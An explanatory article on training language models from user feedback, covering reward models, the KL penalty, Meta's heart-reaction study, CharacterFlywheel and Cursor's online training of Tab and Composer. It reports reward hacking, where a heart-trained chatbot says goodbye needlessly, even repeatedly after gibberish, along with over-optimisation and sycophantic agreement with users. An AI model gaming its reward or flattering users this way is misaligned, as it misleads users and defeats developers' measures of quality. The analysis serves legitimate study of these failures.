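# Feedback from end users and what it does to language model answers: quality, diversity and bias

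## How feedback from users reaches later answers

User feedback is any reaction to a language model's answer, such as a rating or a correction, that shapes later answers. Explicit feedback is a reaction that someone gives in order to rate an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a written comment. Implicit feedback is a reaction that a developer infers from behaviour, such as rephrasing a request, keeping an edit or giving up and leaving. Developers want both kinds because they come from the product's users and cost little to collect. It is less clear whether they make answers better. Training on them might also make answers more alike, or pull answers towards what the users already believed.

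### Three routes for one complaint

Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with cheese, and writes back that it should have been vegan. That complaint can change later answers in three ways.

The simplest way for feedback to reach later answers is to stay in the conversation. The model receives the user's complaint as part of the text of the next request, so a user who objects that a recipe isn't vegan can get a vegan one within seconds. The model itself does not change, so other users are unaffected, and the effect ends when the user opens a new chat.

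The complaint can also enter a user profile, a stored summary of one person's preferences, traits or history that the model reads before answering. When the same user asks for a lasagne recipe a week later, the model gives a vegan one without the user having to specify it. The profile affects answers from the next conversation onwards, but still only for that user.

The third route is training. The developer pools the complaint with many others and uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The delay can be a night or many months, depending on how often the developer retrains. The change reaches everyone who uses the new version, including people who have never rated anything.

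The settings of current products keep these routes apart. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists separate controls for memory and model training, and a temporary chat in ChatGPT feeds neither as long as it stays temporary. A complaint about cheese in such a chat would change the next recipe but would not affect later chats. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT further on people's other conversations unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. When a user of Claude rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID, and may train on it, as its *Is my data used for training* explains.

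Much of what users complain about should never reach the third route, training the model that everyone uses. If a developer trained that model on the vegan complaint, people who asked for an ordinary pasta recipe would get one without cheese. The recipe example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026). The researchers collected critical reactions from real chat logs and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each should apply to all future users asking the same question. It classified 47.9% as applying to all of them. A human annotator checked 165 of the classifications and marked 86.1% as correct. So roughly half of the complaints should affect only the conversation or the user's profile, if they should affect anything.

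### How training uses a rating

To train on users' reactions, a developer must first turn them into numbers, usually with a reward model, which is trained to predict how well people will rate an answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the common design, a language model with a small added output layer that returns a single score for a prompt and an answer together.

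How the reward model learns depends on the kind of rating. Some products occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. For such pairs the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two answers. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as likely as possible. Because only differences in reward matter, adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change any prediction.

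When users rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, there is no second answer to compare it with, so the developer trains a yes-or-no classifier instead. The chance of a thumbs-up is then the logistic function of the reward itself, and a reward of zero means that a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down are equally likely. This is convenient because most products collect single ratings, but single ratings contain some noise that paired comparisons avoid. When one person compares two answers to the same question, the difficulty of the question and the person's mood affect both answers. With single ratings, an answer about tax forms may score badly because people dislike tax forms.

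The developer then trains the language model to write answers with a high reward. Pushed too far, this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an imitation of human judgement and has mistakes that training can exploit. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises by a route that does not deliver what the score was meant to measure. Lambert's examples of over-optimised models include repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

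average reward − β × drift from the starting model

Drift here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p_new / p_old) over the answers that the new model writes, where p_new and p_old are an answer's probabilities under the new and old models. It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the new model often writes answers that the old one almost never wrote.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as the starting point for their own method:

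new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Training reweights the answers the model could already give, so an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however much people would have liked it.

β (beta) sets how hard the reward pulls. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and 73% of users prefer the first, which corresponds to a lead of 1 in reward. With β at 5, the trained model gives the first answer 55% of the time. With β at 1 it gives it 73% of the time, matching the split among users. At 0.5 the share is 88%, and at 0.1 it is above 99.9%. In that last case more than a quarter of the users preferred an answer that the model now practically never gives, and the reward model did not have to make a single error for this to happen.

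The same arithmetic holds for training on written feedback. *RLVF* (2024) derives the best solution when preferred answers come from one distribution and unwanted answers come from the model's starting distribution. The solution reproduces the preferred distribution when β is 1 and exaggerates the difference between the two distributions when β is smaller. For example, if a model opens 20% of its answers with a greeting and the preferred distribution has 40%, a β of 0.5 raises the model's share to 64%.

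Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty maintains diversity and prevents a collapse onto single high-reward answers. It does so only if β is large enough compared with the gaps in reward, as the numbers above show. Their method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model. Instead, it raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. It is designed to reach the same solution, so β has the same meaning.

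No choice of β corrects the reward model's errors. Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable in this kind of training and describes an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers split a set of preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against the first reward model. After about 150,000 training samples, the language model's scores kept rising on the first reward model but not on the second.

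### The first systems that learned from their users

Researchers trained earlier chatbots on feedback from conversations. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated from each message whether the user was satisfied. If the estimate was low, it asked what it should have said instead, and the researchers periodically retrained it on the replies. Its accuracy at picking the right response out of 20 rose by between 1.6 and 9.4 percentage points, with the largest gain where it had started with the least training data, though its "users" were crowdworkers. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) used 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that members of the public gave to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 between August and November 2022. Training a version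 with 3 billion parameters directly on these ratings raised its score from a reward model only from 83.3% to 85.1%, while the overlap with answers written by experts fell. Training a separate reward model on the ratings and using it to label the rest of the conversations worked better, raising the score to 89.5%. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the answers from the final, much larger model, BlenderBot 3x, as good, against 85.3% for its predecessor, but the reward model behind that result had also learned from crowdworkers' labels and safety datasets, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the public's ratings alone. Both systems predate current assistants. The 2019 chatbot chose its replies from a stock of existing sentences, and Meta gathered these ratings in the months before ChatGPT came out.

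### Users compared with paid annotators

Most preference data for well-known models has come from annotators, people paid to judge answers under written guidelines. Lambert estimates that even a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over roughly six weeks and instructions that cover priorities and edge cases. Paying annotators lets the developer decide which answers get rated and what counts as good.

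Users have a big advantage over annotators because they know what they wanted. An annotator who sees a well-written recipe, for example, cannot tell that the person asking is vegan. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge messages from the BlenderBot data, some of which users had already rated. The crowdworkers called 89.7% of the liked messages good, compared with 82.5% of the unrated ones, so a thumbs-up did carry information. But they also approved of 53.2% of the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical. Careless or hostile flags must explain part of that disagreement, and another part may well come from users who could see that an answer missed their point when a stranger could not.

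Accuracy is hard to interpret when the reference labels come from annotators. In the BlenderBot study, a classifier trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was 80.7% accurate, while one trained on a quarter as many crowdworker labels reached 88.8%. However, the test used only examples on which three crowdworkers had agreed. It therefore measured how well users' ratings predict crowdworkers' labels, and gives little evidence about which group was right when they disagreed.

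Few users rate the answers they get. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that developers using Cider Chat, a coding assistant, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Ratings were more common on BlenderBot, where a banner told visitors that feedback could improve the system. There, 31% of users left at least one rating, but they rated fewer than one message in twenty. Because ratings are scarce, researchers are interested in implicit feedback, such as the sentiment of a user's next message. In Cider Chat, this was available for about 67% of conversations, and several research groups now train models on such follow-up messages.

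Users who give feedback choose when to give it, so their ratings are not a random sample. About 30% of BlenderBot's visitors tried to provoke the chatbot or sent it abuse. They pressed thumbs-up on 1.5% of messages, compared with 2.6% for other visitors. Xu and colleagues dropped users whose ratings disagreed too often with a classifier's predictions, which improved accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Such a filter cannot distinguish malicious users from honest ones with unusual tastes. It also requires a record of which ratings came from the same account, which a developer may lose by detaching ratings from user IDs.

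The last difference matters most for bias. People often ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they may not be able to tell whether the response is true, but they can tell whether it is pleasant, confident and in line with what they already thought. Ratings based on those qualities reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or of their interests. Lambert relays a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, as end users always do. Annotators can also favour sycophantic answers, and Lambert traces sycophancy to human habits that labelling instructions seldom address. But an annotator has less at stake in someone else's business plan than the person who wrote it. The best-known failure is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

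### Measuring quality, diversity and bias

Quality means that answers serve the request better than before. One measure is the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers the new answer to the old one. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model used to grade or compare answers. Where a task has a checkable result, such as code that must run, researchers can count successes instead. They can also count how many known errors the new answer fixes.

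These measures can contradict each other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 real cases in which a user had criticised an answer, and had two models rewrite each answer, once with the criticism and once without it. Seeing the criticism raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the small Qwen3-8B. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged pairs of rewrites without seeing the criticism. Among pairs where only the rewrite made with the criticism had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that rewrite just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Someone relying on this judge's win rate could easily have concluded that the feedback was useless.

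The count of fixed problems also came from a model, and on the real complaints its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The result is more convincing on 2,000 answers in which the researchers had planted an error. Agreement with human judgments was 0.81 on these answers, and including the complaint still raised the share of errors fixed, from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller. Results also depend on the test questions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' follow-up messages improved a model's results on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer, more complex ones.

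Output diversity, or how much answers differ, has two forms that need separate measurements. One is the number of distinct ideas, positions or phrasings a model gives when it receives the same prompt a hundred times. The other is how much answers differ between users who ask the same thing. One can fall while the other rises, as when a profile gives every user a narrow, predictable kind of answer but makes answers differ more between users. Training on pooled ratings with a small β would reduce both. Less diversity is a loss when a user asks for baby names or arguments about a disputed law, but not when a user asks for a sum, which has one right answer.

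Bias reinforcement means that answers move towards the rater's prior view without any new evidence. If a user correctly objects to a date and the model changes it, the feedback has improved the answer. Giving vegan recipes to a vegan serves a preference rather than a belief. But if a user who thinks vaccines are dangerous gives a thumbs-down to an answer that disagrees, and later answers become more sympathetic to that view, the feedback has reinforced a bias, because the rating added no evidence about vaccines. To detect this, a researcher has to know what the rater believed beforehand and compare the answers before and after the feedback, ideally on questions where the truth is known. Running the same test with raters who hold the opposite view also helps, because if the answers move towards each group's own view, evidence cannot be the reason.

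## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

People who use Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold an answer to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a language model to write answers that attract more hearts, then tested it on the chatbot's users. The version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them. It also scored lower on Meta's existing measure of helpfulness, and it sometimes said goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation.

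### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They say that the choice of a signal often begins with "vibes", which they then check. They used retention as the measure of satisfaction, and counted new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of being retained varied with each kind of first-day reaction, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts the person sent that day.

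When the first-day rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning (the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning) were 1.08 times as high. If 30% of new users normally return, about 31.6% would return in a group whose heart rate was ten points higher. The same increase in thumbs-up multiplied the odds by 1.05, and in thumbs-down by 0.93. Hearts had the strongest positive link with returning, which was one reason for training on them.

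This doesn't show that getting people to press more hearts makes them return. Someone who already likes the chatbot will probably press more hearts and also come back more often, whatever it writes. Controlling for the number of prompts each person sends removes some of that difference, but two people who send ten prompts each can still differ greatly in enthusiasm. A randomised trial could settle this by comparing retention among users of a heart-trained model and users of an ordinary one. Meta ran such a trial, but the paper reports only its effect on hearts.

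Even if the link were causal, its effect in this experiment would be tiny. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, so a difference of ten percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate. If the regression measured hearts as a share of messages, the biggest gain in the trial, from 0.1% to 0.128%, would multiply the odds of returning by about 1.0002.

Chai Research, which makes a chatbot app, chose retention as its main goal, measured as the share of new users who send a message on day 30. Because that is slow and costly to measure, it used average conversation length as a substitute. Conversation length favours answers that keep people talking, whereas hearts turned out to favour answers that end the conversation, so a signal's correlation with retention evidently leaves open much of what a model will learn from it. Meta itself was also training customisable chatbots to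 start conversations with users, partly to bring them back, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*.

### A model that predicts hearts

To turn hearts into a reward, the researchers trained a yes-or-no classifier on one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a label for whether the answer got a heart. A random million would have included only about a thousand hearts, so the researchers upsampled answers with hearts to 10% of the data, or 100,000 examples. Upsampling inflates the predicted chance of a heart, so the scores are useful for comparing answers but not as probabilities.

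Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example. This label is crude because almost all good answers get no heart. An answer that annoyed someone was labelled the same as one that satisfied someone who never uses emoji. As a result, the reward can favour an answer that gets hearts from two people in a thousand and irritates hundreds over one that gets a heart from one person and satisfies the rest.

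On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model gave a randomly chosen hearted answer a higher score than a randomly chosen unhearted one about 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the conversation rather than the answer. The model's input includes the user's messages, and a user who has just written a grateful message is presumably more likely to heart the next answer, whatever it says.

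Han and colleagues checked whether training on single ratings could teach a model to rank two answers to the same question. They took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic, threw away one answer from each pair, and labelled the other good or bad depending on whether annotators had preferred it. The resulting model was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. But this test was easier than learning from hearts, because each label still came from a comparison within one question and so lacked the noise of real single ratings.

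A better argument for the reward model is that it predicted what users did. The researchers scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average scores and the heart rates in live A/B tests. Meta could therefore use the score to spot a version that would get fewer hearts before releasing it. None of those ten versions had been trained directly to raise hearts, though, so the correlation could not show whether the score would still predict heart rates after a model was over-optimised for it.

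The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, even though users did give hearts to factual answers that seemed correct to them. The researchers concluded that the model would probably help only with tone and style. It also gave low scores to some valid refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped. The researchers left most of them in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the low scores.

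### Adding hearts to helpfulness and safety

Han and colleagues started with Llama 3 70B, a Meta model already trained to follow instructions, and trained it on three rewards at once. The helpfulness reward came from annotators' choices between pairs of answers, and the safety reward came from annotators' judgments of harmful answers. The third reward was the predicted chance that a user would react to the answer with a heart.

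Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, which were scored with that set's reward. Training then made answers like the highest-scoring one more likely, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Answers in the heart set were therefore chosen only for their predicted hearts. Annotators' judgments of helpfulness could restrain the model only through its training on other prompts.

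The researchers fixed the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3, and trained three versions with heart weights of 0, 0.1 (which they call "moderate") and 0.3 ("aggressive"). Because the weights add up to more than one, hearts had about 9% of the total weight in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
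| Change in heart rate with real users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because only differences between scores are meaningful in a reward learned from pairs. If these are the raw scores, then by the Bradley-Terry formula annotators would be expected to choose the aggressive version's answer over the baseline's about 44% of the time (a gap of 0.25), and the moderate version's about 48% of the time (a gap of 0.07). By this measure, the moderate version was barely worse than the baseline and the aggressive one was noticeably worse, though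 a small average drop can include a few very bad answers among many unchanged ones.

Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and did not rise further in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues had generally found that hearts correlated positively with helpfulness and negatively with safety, yet the larger heart weight hurt helpfulness. They attribute this to a limited training budget, in which effort spent on hearts is not available for the other two goals.

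### How large the gain was

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The aggressive version raised the heart rate by 28%, from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, which is only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The moderate version gained about 10 per 100,000. The paper gives no thumbs-down rates for the trial, so we can't tell whether other users disliked the same change.

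The researchers put the 95% confidence interval for the 28% gain at roughly 19% to 37%, and for the 9.7% gain at roughly 1% to 19%. They calculated both as if every prompt were an independent trial. But Meta randomised users, and one user can send many prompts. Someone who puts a heart on everything adds many hearts to whichever version they get, so the true margin of error is wider than the calculated one. It is reasonable to be unsure about the smaller gain, because a standard error only 8% larger would make it statistically insignificant. It is still reasonable to believe the larger gain, because its standard error would have to be about three times as large.

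The actual gains were also somewhat smaller than the reward model predicted. The average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% in the moderate version and by 33% in the aggressive one. The language model may have learned some things that raise the predicted scores more than they please people, but the intervals are so wide that the gap could also be chance.

### More cheer, fewer questions and needless goodbyes

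Han and colleagues read answers from the three versions and found the clearest change in tone. The heart-trained models' answers were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier also rated them as more positive. Answer length hardly changed. When a user expressed thanks, the baseline wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while the heart-trained version wished them a blessed day "filled with joy, love, and positivity". Among the most common uses, the gain in hearts was largest for role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

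Answers from both heart-trained versions contained about half as many follow-up questions. Some of the missing questions may not matter, since the count included stock phrases like "How can I help you further?" But in one of the paper's examples, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline answer offers to listen and ends with a question about what is on the user's mind. The answer with the higher heart score leaves out that question and adds encouragement and a list of resources. Someone who wanted to talk might well prefer the baseline answer.

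The goodbyes are the clearest case of reward hacking in the study. The share of answers containing "bye" almost quadrupled, from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the aggressive version. In one conversation, the aggressive version said goodbye after the user typed gibberish, and again after each later message. The paper says that the moderate version showed no visible reward hacking, which is a little generous. Its rate of "bye" nearly tripled, and in the paper's comparison with the baseline, it answers a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

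This happened because users often press the heart as they leave, when the conversation has gone well and the chatbot is saying something warm. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. In these conversations, the user was satisfied with the earlier help, but the reward model had to credit the last answer, so it learned that farewells score well. The language model could then write the farewell without providing the help that had earned the heart. Han and colleagues call hearts an implicit signal, which seems right in these cases, because people were using the heart to leave politely, not to rate the final message.

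Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts, however. If the extra goodbyes drew hearts at twice the average rate, as natural ones did, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% would have raised hearts by about 2%. Counting farewells that don't use the word "bye" would raise that estimate, but the cheerful tone probably accounts for most of the increase. A warmer reply can be an improvement for someone who came for company, but warmth doesn't help a user who gets a wrong answer about a medicine.

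The researchers limited the goodbyes by trying several heart weights and seeing where the behaviour became obvious. For later work, they suggest counting predicted hearts only for answers that already have a high helpfulness score. This should exclude a fourth goodbye in a row while still allowing a farewell to someone who is leaving. It would have fixed a weakness in their design, which let an answer in the heart set win without being helpful at all.

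### Annotators and users

Han and colleagues justify the approach by arguing that annotators do not represent users, who have their own goals, circumstances and values, so a developer who wants to serve users should learn from their reactions directly. Part of this argument is hard to dispute, and training on heart reactions does seem to have produced a warmer manner that the annotators' reward had not brought out.

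The results support the argument less strongly than they first appear to. As hearts went up, the annotators' measure of helpfulness went down, which could mean either that annotators misjudge what users want or that hearts are a poor guide to it. The goodbyes show that the second explanation is at least partly right, since the person typing gibberish is unlikely to have wanted to be sent away four times. Hearts also have their own representation problem, because they come from the few people who choose to react, mostly in emotional conversations. The trial could have separated the two explanations by asking users directly which answers had helped them.

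*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by another Meta team, compares annotators with users more directly. It describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper came out eight months after the heart study, but the versions date from January 2024 to April 2025. The team tried to predict five user reactions: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed closely with a preference model trained on annotators' choices.

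Annotators' preferences were the main reward for these models, and seven of the eight versions released to the public increased users' engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how widely users engaged and 19.4% in how much they engaged once they had started. So paid annotators can predict users' behaviour fairly well. One likely reason is that Meta asked these annotators which answer was more engaging, whereas the annotators in the heart study judged helpfulness. The disagreement between hearts and annotators may therefore have come more from the question Meta asked than from who answered it. Engagement is also not the same as quality, and a week is a short time to find out whether users are glad they spent longer chatting.

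Nie and colleagues concluded that models predicting user reactions were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, for reasons that closely match the heart results. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They also tended to give it to the full answer rather than to a clarifying question that came before it, so the predictor scored wordy answers higher than useful questions. The predictor could also become more accurate by detecting the kind of conversation, since romantic role-play and image requests draw different proportions of positive reactions, or by detecting the user's mood from earlier turns.

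The team dropped the predictions for hearts and kept only those for whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. It used these as extra scores when choosing which sampled answers to train on. This gives users' reactions some influence without making them a training goal in their own right.

The team's twelfth version was over-optimised despite the reliance on annotators. Its answers beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. With real users, the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. It also found that exaggerated style can come from sources other than the reward. In one experiment it hid all emoji from the reward model, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training,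 apparently because the language model copied the style of earlier turns. Some of the cheerfulness in answers from the heart-trained model could have a similar cause.

### Diversity and users' beliefs

Han and colleagues did not measure output diversity. Choosing whichever of four answers seemed most likely to get a heart, over about 10,000 training steps, could easily make answers more alike in tone, though it would not necessarily reduce the range of ideas. Everyone in each group also got the same model, whatever tone they preferred.

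The study also did not record what users believed before a conversation, or whether the heart-trained versions agreed with users more often. There is some reason to worry that they did, because the reward model was poor at recognising false statements, and hearts increased most in conversations about relationships and companionship, where the chatbot often has only the user's side of the story. If people give hearts to answers that take their side, this training would encourage more such answers. That remains a guess, because a cheerful answer can still disagree with the user, and the study does not report how many did.

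Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* from April 2026 measures both sycophancy and answer diversity in a later model, which powered Meta AI at the time. On conversations chosen or written to provoke sycophancy, the fast version of Muse Spark wrongly went along with the user 62.9% of the time. The slower reasoning version did so 57.9% of the time, and the Meta AI product, which adds further safeguards to the reasoning version, did so 50.1% of the time. Because the conversations were selected this way, these rates don't describe ordinary chats. On open-ended questions, the fast version gave more varied answers than three competing models. Its diversity score, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples, was 0.21, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for the others.

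Neither result is evidence of what training on heart reactions does, because Meta compared finished models that differ in many other ways. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark was trained on data from users' interactions with the model, but it doesn't mention emoji reactions.

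## Cursor: training on edits that programmers keep or reject

Cursor is a code editor that uses language models to write and change code. Its developers trained two of those models on what programmers did with the output, without needing users to press a heart or a thumbs-up. Tab is an autocomplete model that suggests the next edit while someone is typing. Composer is an agent that works through a task by reading files, running commands and editing code. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build in November, as Ehsan reports in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026), but Cursor published these results earlier, under the old name.

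### A reward for suggesting at the right moment

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and in 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or carries on without it. Every suggestion shown therefore produces some kind of feedback, whereas Meta AI users rarely gave hearts.

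Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to make a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making the suggestion is

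0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive exactly when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15, so a model that maximises the reward will make the first and withhold the second. If the rewards were 0.9 for an accepted suggestion and −0.1 for a rejected one, the threshold would be 10%.

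On its own, this reward would favour small, safe suggestions. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance earns 0.70 on average, while a ten-line function with a 40% chance earns 0.15, even though the function would save far more typing. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account.

In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, dealt with unwanted suggestions by using a separate small model. It calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it used a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. The model's suggestions vary at random, and training makes those that earned a positive reward more likely and those that earned a negative one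 less likely. The direction in which to change the weights is the average of

reward × gradient of log(probability of the suggestion)

over suggestions made by the current model.

The data needs to come from the current model because logs from an older version show how programmers reacted to what that version wrote. If an update makes Tab start adding long comments, the old logs contain few reactions to them, and further training on those logs could strengthen the habit before any rejections arrive. Researchers call training on the model's own latest output "on-policy". To get such data, Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can train the next one. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours.

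Even on-policy data includes no feedback on suggestions that Tab withholds, because programmers never see them. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at JetBrains, another maker of code editors, in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*. They train classifiers to decide when to request a suggestion and whether to show it. To collect unbiased data for new classifiers, they had to switch off the existing ones, which made the editor seriously worse for users. Tab's random variation should occasionally reveal a suggestion that it would normally withhold, but if the model withholds too many, the data will contain little evidence of it.

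### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 30% of them, roughly the rate at JetBrains, they would accept 300 and not accept 700. The new model would make 790 suggestions with an accept rate of 38.4%, so programmers would accept 303 and not accept 487.

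The total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by about 1%, whatever the starting rate was, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Cursor rounded its figures, so the true rise could be anywhere from almost nothing to 2%. Unwanted suggestions clearly fell, by 30% in the example.

That benefits anyone who finds the interruptions annoying, but Tab could have achieved it without writing better code. If the old model had withheld 210 suggestions that programmers were going to reject, they would have accepted 300 out of 790, or 38%. Real filters are only slightly less precise. A GitHub filter cited by de Moor and colleagues hid 25% of suggestions, and users would have rejected 95% of those it hid. In the example, that would leave about 288 accepted out of 750, also 38%. So Cursor's figures are good evidence that Tab got better at withholding suggestions that programmers would reject, but weak evidence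 that the suggestions themselves improved.

A higher accept rate can come with less useful output. In A/B tests on three programming languages, the JetBrains filter raised the accept rate by between 33% and 48%, but the share of code that came from completions fell by between 10% and 14% in all three. Each test had fewer than 300 users, and none of the falls was statistically significant. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a clearer case. With one new model, the number of accepted suggestions per user did not change significantly, but the amount of accepted text still there 30 seconds later fell by 13%. Cursor gives no such figure for Tab, so we can't tell whether programmers kept more code or less.

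The Copilot team also found that people reject suggestions for reasons unrelated to the code. When it stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, dismissals fell by 22%, with no change to the model. Training on rejections would have penalized the model for some dismissals caused by this repetition.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside attempt to reproduce Cursor's method. The team adapted an editor plugin to report a rejection if the user did not press Tab within 10 seconds. But the team had too few users, so it used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to grade the suggestions instead. Training raised the average grade of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a model about 20 times its size. DeepSeek-V3.1 apparently supplied both the reward and the final grade, so the experiment shows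 that this kind of training can raise the reward it optimizes. It doesn't test whether accept-or-reject signals from people lead to better code.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor had extended live training to its agent. Models like Composer learn mainly in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce the computer quite faithfully, but the person who asked for the code and has to work with it is much harder to simulate. Live training removes the need to simulate that person.

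Each cycle begins when Cursor serves a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to some of its users. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights and tests the updated version on several sets of tasks, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and starts again. Each cycle takes about five hours.

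The speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Even then, the rewards are noisy and Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would also increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

An agent's work is harder to score than a single suggestion. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses to test the software around its agent. The first is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. For the second, a language model reads the user's reply to judge whether they are satisfied, which is likely if they move on to the next feature and unlikely if they paste in an error report.

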